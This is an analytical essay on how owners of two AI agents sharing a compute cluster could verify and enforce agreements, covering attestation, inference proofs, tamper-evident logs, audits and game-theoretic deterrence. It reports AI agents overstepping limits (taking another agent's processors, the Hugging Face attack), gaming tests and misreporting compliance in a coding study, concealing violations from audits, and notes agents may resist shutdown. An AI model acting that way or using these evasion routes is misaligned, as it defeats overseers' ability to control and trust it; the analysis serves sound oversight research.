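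Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, because the signature-based kind can be made to survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work if the defender knows roughly how large the hidden alterations are. The defender could also verify the training itself, but would have to supply the random numbers used in it or check where they came from. Verified training is also slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

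### Behavioural tests and interpretability

Behavioural tests on sample tasks cost little more than running B and require no access to its weights. Suppose the tasks are a random sample of those B will meet in use, and B passes all n of them. With 99% confidence, B then misbehaves on at most

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

of such tasks. That comes to 37% after 10 tests, 4.5% after 100 and 0.9% after 500. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, uses this formula to judge whether a provider has secretly replaced a model.

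Even rare misbehaviour may be unacceptable, and random tests can easily miss it. Suppose B has a good opportunity to take A's processors in one task out of 10,000 and always uses it. A random sample of 500 tasks has a 95% chance of containing no such opportunity, so B would probably pass. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, A's owner would need about 46,000 clean tests. The owner could run fewer tests by building them around tempting situations, but B may find those easier to recognise as tests.

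Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal activity. One common technique is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish between, for example, the activity recorded during honest answers and during deceptive ones. Researchers then apply the probe to new activity, where it might detect a problem while the system's outward behaviour still looks normal.

To use a probe, A's owner needs labelled examples and access to B's weights or to a machine that runs them. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence, because the probe recognises only patterns similar to those in its examples. The second result of Goldwasser and colleagues rules out efficient detection only for the networks it covers, so interpretability may eventually detect a good deal in ordinary language models. For now it is a research tool, and two owners could hardly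 make an agreement depend on it.

### How attestation works between A and B

Attestation identifies the software that a machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of memory that the hardware isolates even from the machine's own operating system. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software in that region, called a hash, which changes if any part of the software changes. It then signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.

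Suppose AI system A will share a job with system B only if B runs an approved model with an approved tool list. The general internet architecture for attestation, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) applies to AI agents, has three roles. B's machine is the attester, a service that the owners of A and B both trust is the verifier, and A is the relying party.

1. The owners approve a model, a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and a tool list, and record the hash of each.
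2. A sends B a new random number, so that B cannot reuse an old report.
3. B's processor signs a report containing that number, the hashes of what it has loaded, and a public key created inside the protected region.
4. The verifier traces the signature back to the manufacturer, checks the random number and compares the hashes with the approved ones.
5. If everything matches, A opens an encrypted connection with the public key from the report. A then knows that the software at the other end is the software in the report.

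Zhou explains that the tool list needs its own check because agents now find and add tools while they run. Adding a tool changes neither the agent's program nor its model, so an attestation of those two would still succeed. For example, an agent approved for writing and testing code might add a web browser from a plugin marketplace.

Zhou's solution is a certificate that names the AI system's model and includes a hash of its complete tool list, with each tool's version and code. Whenever the system requests access, a gate recomputes the hash and refuses the request if the hash has changed. The hash excludes the system's conversations and memories, so ordinary use does not invalidate the certificate. But if a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so the tool's maker can change what it does without changing the hash.

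In Zhou's measurements, checking a certificate takes 97 microseconds. Another version takes about 14 milliseconds and lets B prove that its tools qualify without revealing the whole list.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) runs a similar check in a simulation. Just before each call to an agent's model, a monitor compares the model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions, and blocks the call if anything differs. The simulation leaves out the machine the agent runs on and produces no signed report, so an outsider would have to trust whoever ran the monitor. It also does not recheck agents in other offices or organisations that a request later reaches.

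Attestation adds little computing overhead. *Conditional Recall* cites a slowdown of at most 7% on Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors (GPUs). Intel, AMD and Arm all sell processors with protected regions, but Zhou notes that most hosted model services do not offer attestation. The standards are also incomplete. According to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), the general architecture dates from 2023 and a format for the evidence from 2025, but two specifications for reporting a verifier's conclusions were still drafts in May 2026.

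### What A still does not know

A successful exchange shows that the remote system "was launched with the approved software state" (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). A could still lose its processors in several ways.

The approved model may misbehave. If it is inclined to take A's processors, a valid attestation report will not stop it. The approval therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as behavioural tests. Attestation makes those tests more useful because A's owner can confirm that B runs the model the owner tested.

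*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting conduct as well. Its system, AEGIS, is meant for agents on shared computing clusters. It attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it is permitted to do, and looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. On A and B's cluster, those limits could require each to stay inside its own block. However, AEGIS can attest only to actions it observes.

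B's owner may also run a second copy of B elsewhere. Each report describes one protected region on one machine, so no number of valid reports can show that B's owner has no other machine. A's best protection is to control access. If the scheduler accepts commands only over connections tied to a valid report, an unapproved copy cannot use B's access to the cluster. The copy could still work through a different account, or influence the approved model by sending it messages.

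B's software may change after the check. Repeating the exchange before every important action shortens the time a change can go unnoticed, and a protected environment can also block anything new from loading. But text that a language-model agent reads can change its behavior without changing any file, and Zhou's hash does not cover that text. Check Point's finance agent, which opened a forbidden folder after its teammates did, would have passed this kind of attestation both before and after it broke the rule.

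Finally, A has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the isolation the chip provides. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected regions by observing timing and patterns of memory use. A valid signature also proves little if A's owner suspects that the manufacturer favours B's owner.

Rival states face a more severe version of this problem, which is a useful analogy. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what runs in each other's data centres. They think five years of serious effort could change this. One of their schemes combines special-purpose verification hardware with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected.

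### Proof that a system has deleted what it learned

Attestation can also support a promise to forget. Suppose A has found a faster way to run B's job, worth 4 to B, and offers to sell it for 2. B wants to see the method before paying. After seeing it, B would get 4 by refusing to buy and using the method anyway, but only 2 by buying. A expects this, so it doesn't reveal the method. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. If B had to forget the method after refusing, refusing would be worth 0 and B would buy.

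Humans cannot forget on demand. *Conditional Recall* argues that AI systems can, if trusted hardware enforces the deletion. For A and B, the procedure could be:

1. A copy of B starts in a protected environment, and A uses attestation to confirm what software runs there.
2. A encrypts the method with a key that exists only inside the environment.
3. The copy reads the method and decides whether to buy.
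4. If it buys, the environment releases the method to B and the payment to A. If it refuses, the environment reports the refusal and erases everything else.

Without the encryption, B might keep a hidden copy of the method. A's evidence is that the method never left the environment. The same procedure cannot show that B has forgotten something it learned elsewhere, since B may have stored it in places A doesn't know about.

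The answer also reveals something about the secret. If B could run the procedure repeatedly with different questions, it might piece the secret together. *Conditional Recall* suggests one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. In theory, quantum mechanics could make such programs possible, but practical versions rely on trusted hardware and share its weaknesses.

Deletion could also destroy evidence, because an agent that can provably erase a trade secret from its memory can also erase any record that it broke an agreement. The owners therefore need to settle in advance what each agent may erase.

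### Proving which model wrote a reply

Someone who does not trust the other side's hardware can ask for a cryptographic proof that a stated model produced a given output. Xia and colleagues describe the main building blocks.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short fingerprint that prevents the provider from changing them later.
2. It runs the model and records every intermediate result.
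3. Matrix multiplication consists of very large sums. In a method called sumcheck, each random challenge halves the number of terms in question, so 30 challenges reduce a sum of about a billion terms to a single value. A false total would almost certainly fail one of the challenges.
4. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table prepared in advance.
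5. The checker confirms that the results fit the published commitment. It does not need the weights.

The time needed to produce a proof has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each new token, the unit of text it processes, so a reply of 2,000 tokens would have taken about 18 days to prove. Newer systems prove many tokens at once. Two from November 2026 are FlashProve and Sable, which Solberg developed at the company MoonMath.ai (*Sable*, 2026).

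| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
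| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The two overhead figures are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's was measured against a standard serving program and Solberg's against Sable's own engine. Sable adds about 6.4 cents to the cost of a 4,096-token request. It is unsuitable for models whose weights must stay secret, because its proofs would reveal the weights after about 20,000 requests.

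FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a modified model that uses whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point rounding varies with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests, so an ordinary model has no single correct output to prove. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit original in its preferred next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would be unchanged, even at the lower rate. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched those from FlashProve's version.

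A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number model to its users, who may notice a difference. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests changed by less than 2 percentage points.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove the replies of ordinary services without changing their arithmetic. The most GPU time reported for a proof is 450 seconds, for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song is an independent researcher, and other groups have yet to confirm the result.

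Solberg explains that FlashProve checks only one token per request by default. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the model's weights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

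If these systems mature, A could confirm that the approved model wrote B's plan for the night's work, but A would still need evidence that B followed it. Zhou identifies a similar gap in chains of agents. If B acts on a message from an agent that nobody can verify, a proof about B shows only that B processed the message correctly, not that the message was true.

### Running the computation again

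Recomputation is a less demanding way to check an output. A verifier runs the stated model on the same input and compares the results. The verifier needs access to the model and an authentic record of the input, and the method works only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time, as it often does with fixed settings. Zhou cites an experiment in which more than 98% of tokens matched, and another in which outputs on one type of graphics processor were identical.

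Hosted models are less consistent. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers, using a score that is 1 when two outputs match character for character. Repeated runs averaged 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, while outputs from different providers scored 0.114. A verifier could easily notice that someone had replaced Haiku, but replacing Kimi would be harder to notice because its repeated answers differ from one another almost as much as answers from different models.

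Zhou suggests accepting prose with a similarity score of 0.10 or more. The average score for different providers is higher than that, so a replacement model could often pass. Zhou therefore combines four measures of similarity, which improves detection. Zhou found that agents that write code repeat their outputs exactly, so the threshold for them can be as high as 0.98.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster alternative to full cryptographic proofs. The provider commits to all the internal values of a run and later reveals a few that the verifier selects. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the same computation. Checking takes 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the evidence is about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. The guarantee is weaker because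 it depends on the assumption that different models produce recognisably different internal values. The paper supports this assumption with experiments, whereas full proofs rest on mathematical problems that cryptographers have studied for decades.

### Logs that the checked system cannot alter

A hash chain can protect a log by including in each entry a fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks its link to the later ones. *AI Identity* (2026) describes AuditableLLM, which records every update to a model in such a chain, including fine-tuning and deliberate unlearning. B's owner could use it to show that the model has not changed since its last inspection, if every update goes through AuditableLLM.

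If B held the only copy, it could rewrite the whole chain and recompute the fingerprints. A can guard against this by keeping the latest fingerprint. In Zhou's design, the sender also signs each message, so B cannot later claim to have received a different instruction.

These precautions protect only the entries that get written. If B writes its own log, it can leave out the moment it took A's processors. A log written by the scheduler is better, but both agents in the original example had found a way around the scheduler. The owners would need lower-level records, such as the hardware's own counts of which job used which processor.

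In Zhou's tests with groups of 5 to 20 agents, certificates, checks and logs together added less than 0.02% overhead. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms. Zhou designed both the system and the attacks, so an opponent who had studied the system might evade detection.

### Reasons open to audit

Sometimes A can see what B is doing but not why. B might ask for extra processors because its job has failed and needs a restart, or because it wants to slow A down. B can explain its request, but an explanation that A cannot check is weak evidence of B's motive.

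*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tests explanations made up of separate claims that the other side can check. A trader agent proposes a trade, and a risk-manager agent approves or rejects it. Both run on the language model GPT-4.1. The trader attaches a short text and up to four claims about its intention, two risk limits and its confidence. The risk manager audits the proposal with a set probability, comparing some of the claims with the true values.

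The researchers focused on trades that were just within the limits. Without claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of these trades when it never audited and none when it always audited. With claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. Fewer than 1% of all approved trades in this series broke the limits.

Much of this difference comes from the experiment's rules, which required the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that came without claims. The claims were just as effective without audits, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of supplying structured information than for the value of checking it. Bańka and Chudziak also did not test a condition in which the trader explained itself in ordinary prose.

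The evidence that audits deterred lying is weaker still. In their model, a trader gains V if a bad trade gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it. Leaving aside the small cost of writing the explanation, honesty pays if the probability of detection is at least

V / (V + L).

The probability of detection needed to deter lying is 1/3 when V = 1 and L = 2, and 2/3 when V = 2 and L = 1. The risk manager audited only 30% of proposals in these tests, so the probability of detection was at most 0.3 and lying would have been worthwhile in both cases. Yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved trades broke the limits. Something other than the risk of an audit must have kept the rate low, perhaps GPT-4.1's tendency to report accurately.

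Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that checking one random claim works about as well as checking all four, because the share of bad approvals was similar. But no audit of a single claim failed, while audits of two and four claims failed 22% and 26% of the time. The single-claim audits probably missed inconsistencies that the larger ones found.

On the cluster, B could attach claims such as "my job failed at 2 a.m." and "I need 40 processors for one hour" to its request, and A could compare both with the scheduler's records. A has no record against which to check a claim about B's intention, whereas the experiment's software had assigned each trader an intention and could look it up.

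## Detection, punishment and repeated dealings

The available checks will miss some violations and report some that never happened. They can still deter A from violating the agreement if A would lose enough when caught. When A and B deal with each other repeatedly, the prospect of losing B's future cooperation can be enough to deter A without a court or a fine.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose A and B share the cluster night after night. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that they will share it again after each night. Both stay inside their own blocks until the monitoring reports a violation, and then both defect for good. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. The detection probability, m, is the chance that the monitoring reports a violation on the night it happens.

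By defecting tonight, A gains T − R. If the monitoring catches it, A gets P instead of R on every later night. The expected number of later nights is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if

m × δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P) ≥ T − R,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × (T − R)/(R − P).

With the standard payoffs, T − R and R − P are both 1. If δ is 0.8, A and B can expect four more nights after tonight, and m must be at least 0.25, so monitoring that misses three violations out of four is good enough. Defecting on several nights doesn't help A, because the same comparison applies to each defection.

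Now let f be the chance per night that the monitoring reports a violation although both agents stayed in their blocks. False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. A's good conduct lowers the chance of an alarm only from m to f, and the cooperation it protects is worth less because a false alarm may soon end it anyway. Cooperation is now worth (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)) more than permanent mutual defection, so restraint holds if

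δ(m − f)(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)) ≥ T − R.

With the standard payoffs this becomes

m ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f.

At δ = 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.45.

| δ | Expected nights, including tonight | Required m, no false alarms | Required m, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
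| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | Impossible |

These figures assume that the payoffs are the same every night and for both agents, that both know m, f and δ, and that both see every alarm. They also assume that B can't tell from its own slow job that A has defected, since otherwise m would be close to 1. The rate f applies to the pair as a whole. If each agent separately had a 0.1 risk of a false accusation, the requirement at δ = 0.8 would be about 0.59. Even when the inequality holds, mutual defection every night remains an equilibrium.

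Permanent defection is a harsh response to an alarm that may be false. Suppose the agents instead defect for three nights and then resume cooperating. With δ = 0.8 and f = 0.1, cooperation is worth 4.2 more than permanent mutual defection, compared with 3.6 under the grim trigger. But the milder punishment deters less, so the required m rises from 0.45 to 0.71.

Waiting for more evidence can also weaken deterrence. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) gives an example in which an overseer restricts an AI agent's access if any of n audit signals takes a suspicious value. For one kind of deviation, the chance of a restriction is 1 − (3/5)ⁿ, or 40% with one signal, 64% with two and 78% with three. If each signal takes a night and the chance that the parties' dealings continue through each night, δ, is 0.8, the chance that the restriction arrives before those dealings end is 32%, 41% and 40%. The third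 signal therefore slightly weakens deterrence.

The inequality also assumes that A responds to expected losses, which is uncertain for current language models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which they could cheat by editing the tests or writing code for special cases. A stated threat of review deterred only one of the models registered for the experiment, but a one-sentence statement of the rule stopped all of them from cheating. An instruction may prevent cheating better than a penalty, at least with these models and modest temptations. How language models respond to repetition and reputation is a separate experimental question.

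### What continuation means for an AI system

For two companies, δ is roughly the chance that both will still be trading. For AI systems, it is less clear what has to continue when an owner can copy, retrain or shut down one of the parties.

A's owner could delete A after an alarm and start an identical copy under a new name. If B treats the copy as a stranger, the copy gets the benefits of cooperation again and A's side loses almost nothing. The record therefore has to be tied to something hard to replace, such as the owner's account or a key built into the hardware. If the record is tied to the model, so that all copies share it, copying can strengthen deterrence. When a hundred copies of A have a hundred partners, one detected violation could end cooperation with all of them. This deters A only if its decisions take into account what happens to its copies.

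Retraining matters if it changes A's goals. If there is a 10% chance each night that A's developer will train it to pursue something else, δ falls from 0.8 to 0.72 for the present A, and the required m rises to 0.39. An agent that cares only about finishing tonight's job has a δ of 0, no matter how long its owner keeps it running.

In theory, repeated dealings give systems a reason to cooperate only if the shutdown date is uncertain. If A and B know they will be shut down after Friday night, neither has a reason to cooperate that night. Nothing they do on Thursday can then change what happens on Friday, so they defect on Thursday as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night.

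Many language-model agents also start each session with no memory of the last. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a design for long-lived personal assistants that keeps the record outside the agent. Before each task, the software adds a short statement of the agent's pay, tenure and role to its context, and it periodically promotes or demotes the agent. The agent has to trust whoever writes the statement. Forgetting may sometimes help, because an agent that can't count past rounds may be unable to tell which one is the last, much as the AI systems in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* can't tell tests from real tasks.

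An agent that values future rounds enough to cooperate now also has a reason to resist being shut down or having its goals changed. An owner who wants to keep control may therefore prefer an agent that gives future rounds little weight (a low δ) and rely on locked permissions to restrain it. But then the agent's partner cannot count on the threat of ending cooperation to deter it from cheating.

### When little time is left to punish

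RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Sytsma and Moon, models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the first stage, each state decides how much to oversee its own AI industry beyond what it needs for domestic purposes. In the second, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each period, a state can comply with a mutual limit, race openly or cheat in secret, and neither state can directly observe whether the other is complying.

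The model's main result for deterrence is that detection deters less as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat. For a simplified version using the inequality, suppose AGI arrives with probability λ in each period and nothing else can end the interaction. Then δ is 1 − λ, and with the standard payoffs m must be at least λ/(1 − λ). This minimum is 0.05 when λ is 5%, 0.25 when it is 20% and 0.67 when it is 40%. When λ is above 50%, the minimum exceeds 1, so even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

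States are only an analogy here, but any AI systems that expect a decisive moment face the same timing problem. For example, A might be about to gain permanent control of the scheduler, after which B could no longer punish it. RAND recommends preparing instruments that tie what happens after AGI to conduct before it, while ordinary punishment can still back them up. For instance, A could leave a deposit with a third party and get it back only if the monitoring has reported no violation. On the last night, with m = 0.25 and no false alarms, a deposit of 4 offsets the temptation of 1. With a false alarm rate of f = 0.1, the deposit would have to be about 6.7, because A might lose it even if it was honest.

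In RAND's model, a state that can't see what its own AI industry is doing can't prove compliance to a rival, and the side with more to lose from transparency determines whether restraint is feasible. Similarly, if A's owner keeps no reliable records of A's actions, it can't prove A's compliance to B's owner.

The fear of catastrophe carries over less easily to AI systems. RAND finds that a state is partly self-deterred if it expects to suffer from a disaster its cheating might cause, although this doesn't stop a state that cheats only to reach AGI first. An AI system would be self-deterred only if the disaster would be a loss given its goals.

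Punishment could also go beyond racing to sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that in a single round the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although mutual cooperation would produce the most growth. If sabotage reduced P from 1 to 0 on the cluster, the required m at δ = 0.8 would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Both agents would also lose twice as much on each night of punishment, including after a false alarm.

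### Audits that lead to better concealment

A fixed m is another simplification, because an agent that expects an audit can try to hide the evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies an AI agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal it, for example by rewriting its command history. The agent's provider commits to a lottery that determines how the work will be evaluated, and sets the size of the penalty and the training objective.

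More auditing deters some agents but makes the remaining violators conceal more, which can lower the chance of catching them. As a made-up example, suppose a violation is worth G, the penalty is 10, and an agent can destroy the evidence in 80% of cases by giving up 2.

| | Audits on 20% of nights | Audits on 40% of nights |
|---|---|---|
| Violating openly is worth | G − 2 | G − 4 |
| Violating with concealment is worth | G − 2.4 | G − 2.8 |
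| Audits deter agents whose gain is below | 2 | 2.8 |
| Chance of catching each remaining violator | 20% | 8% |

Doubling the audits deters the agents whose gain lies between 2 and 2.8. The remaining violators start hiding what they do, and the audits catch them less than half as often. An owner who looked only at the number of detected violations would overestimate the improvement. Gans and Holden also show that each agent that keeps violating can do more harm to third parties than before.

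Larger penalties can deter an agent despite concealment if some evidence survives. In the example, concealment reduces the agent's gain from 5 to 3, and an audit still finds evidence 20% of the time. To deter the agent, the audit probability times the penalty must therefore be at least 15. With a penalty of 10, even auditing every night fails, but with a penalty of 1,000, auditing 1.5% of nights is enough. If concealment destroyed all the evidence, no penalty would deter this agent.

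Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

1. Evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
2. The agent can't find out in advance whether an audit will take place.
3. The penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

Suppose the agent with a gain of 5 could give up 1 each night to learn whether there will be an audit. It would violate only on nights without one, and it would profit as long as audits fell on fewer than 80% of nights, however large the penalty. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* randomises its audits for this reason and treats predictable audits as no better than none for an agent that tries to game them.

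Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to exploit particular vulnerabilities and submit the answer strings they found. Many agents already had the strings by unauthorised means. They kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained the strings and wanted to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader didn't check this. Most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and stopping earned no credit. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which would lose them at most the credit for the task, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. Agents that thought they had already been disqualified had no credit left to lose.

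The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden blame the size of the penalty and a grader that was worth learning about because it was fixed in advance. They suggest giving credit for stopping, which reduces the net gain from a violation. A developer could do this in training, but B's owner couldn't do it for A, just as it can't write a larger penalty into A's training objective. When systems have separate owners, one can punish the other only by withdrawing the benefits of cooperation, unless the owners have also agreed on a deposit or a fine.

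The working paper has not gone through peer review, and its agents understand the lottery perfectly. Gans and Holden note that a stated penalty does not necessarily change how an AI agent ranks its actions. An agent may also give up little by concealing its actions if it uses the provider's computing resources to do so. In the coding experiment from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, where the agents couldn't alter their logs, 22% of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of solutions disguised a special case as a general rule.

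### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

Penalties can also suppress conduct that does no harm. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) compare penalties for everyone who takes risks with penalties only for those who had promised not to. The players in their model are AI developers, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy.

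Two developers race for a prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost 1, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. Skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out that developer's gains. Before the race, the two can agree to take precautions. In a population of 100 developers, the more successful strategies spread by imitation.

| Strategy | Accepts the agreement | Conduct |
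|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Takes precautions if the other signs, and punishes cheats |
| Non-punishing signer | Yes | Takes precautions if the other signs, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always skips precautions |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always skips precautions |
| Independent | No | Always takes precautions |

Developers skip precautions when the risk of disaster is below 33% and take them when it is above 78%, and in both cases the population as a whole does better as a result. The dilemma lies between those levels, where developers tend to skip precautions even though the population would gain from them.

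Punishment slows the punished developer and, to some extent, the punisher. If developers punish all risk-taking and lose little speed by doing so, they suppress it even across much of the low-risk range, where it is beneficial. If punishing slows both sides equally, risk-taking remains common in much of the dilemma range. The voluntary agreement improves both results. When risk is low, open risk-takers can avoid punishment by refusing to sign. In the lower part of the dilemma range, signers who punish dominate, because they skip precautions when their partner refuses to sign and so can't be exploited by open risk-takers. Some cheats still remain when punishment is weak.

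Han and colleagues find much the same when an outside institution punishes. A smaller institutional penalty does less damage at low risk but also achieves less in the dilemma range. The comparison somewhat favours the institution, because the model doesn't count the institution's costs, whereas peers lose speed when they punish.

Violations are always visible in this model, so it doesn't show how the agreement would perform when m is low. In the model, a disaster also harms only the developer that took the risk. If it harmed outsiders too, risk-taking would benefit society in fewer cases, and letting developers opt out would be harder to defend. The most useful lesson for AI systems is that openly refusing a limit gives the other side information. B can protect itself from an A that refuses, but an A that signs and cheats may exploit B before B can react.

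### Who pays for punishment

On the cluster, a grim trigger also punishes B. After an alarm, both agents get 1 a night instead of the 2 they would get by starting again. A can propose a fresh start, and B gains by accepting. But the threat no longer deters A if A expects B to accept.

One solution is to let the punisher benefit from the punishment. Suppose that after an alarm, A must stay in its block for one night while B takes A's processors, and then both return to cooperation. B gets 3 that night instead of 2, so it has a reason to carry out the punishment. At δ = 0.8 with no false alarms, A would rather accept the penalty than prolong the dispute, and the scheme deters A if m is at least 0.625. But B now gains from accusing an honest A, so someone other than B has to decide whether a violation took place.

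Proving a violation can be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 on access to AI models while investigating the Hugging Face attack. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files. METR had to rely on AI to read them and had some doubts about whether the AI's answers were true. B's owner would be unlikely to spend that much to prove the theft of one night's processing.

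Limited review capacity can also reduce m. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a regulator and a firm and finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When people have to review what the AI flags, its false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations.

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 honest jobs and five dishonest ones a night. The monitor flags 90% of the dishonest jobs and 1% of the honest ones. This produces about 105 alarms, but the staff can review only 20. If they choose at random, each dishonest job has a 17% chance of being detected, which is too low to deter cheating at δ = 0.8. Flagging every dishonest job would raise that chance only to 19%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 90%, because the staff could then review every alarm.

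With more than two agents, each would rather leave enforcement to someone else. If ten agents share the cluster and one uses its own resources to expose a violator, all the honest ones benefit. Han and colleagues' non-punishing signers are what game theorists call second-order free-riders, agents that keep the agreement but don't help enforce it. An institution could spread the burden among all the members. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary theoretical paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), explores another approach, a scoring scheme that uses agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs to discipline them.

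An institution's threats may not be credible either, especially if it depends on those it is supposed to punish. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* draws an analogy with finance, where the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. B would be in a similar position if its work needed A's output every morning. A script that suspends both jobs automatically would spare B the decision, but if both owners can agree to switch it off after an alarm, A can still expect a fresh start.

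## Contracts and mediators tested on language models

A threat to punish is weak when the punisher would rather start over than carry it out. Contracts and mediators avoid this problem because a third party acts on terms fixed in advance. A contract here is a set of enforced payments between the parties that depend on what each does. A mediator is a third party with published rules that chooses an action for every party that delegates to it. In theory, either one can make cooperation a best reply on the cluster even if A and B meet only once. Researchers have tested both on language models.

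### How the payoffs change

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates receives a sum M from the other party. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only A cooperates, B pays it M. With M = 1.5, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gains 0.5 by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any M above 1 makes cooperation the better choice in both columns. If M is above 2, however, A would earn more from being compensated for B's defection than from mutual cooperation, so it might try to provoke B into defecting.

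Signing is also a best reply, because each player gets 2 if both sign, whereas if either refuses, the contract lapses, both defect and each gets 1. If the enforcer notices only a share m of violations, the sum M must rise above 1/m, which is 4 when m is 0.25.

A mediator needs no payments. Suppose its published rule is to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

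| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates on its own | B defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate on its own | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect on its own | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better when B delegates. But if B defects instead of delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Both agents refusing to sign a contract is also an equilibrium.

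To use a contract, the cluster needs someone who can see what each agent did and can transfer something both agents value. An agent that cares only about finishing its job may not value credits paid to its owner. A mediator needs sole control over the actions it takes for others. If B could delegate to the mediator and still take A's processors itself, B would get 3.

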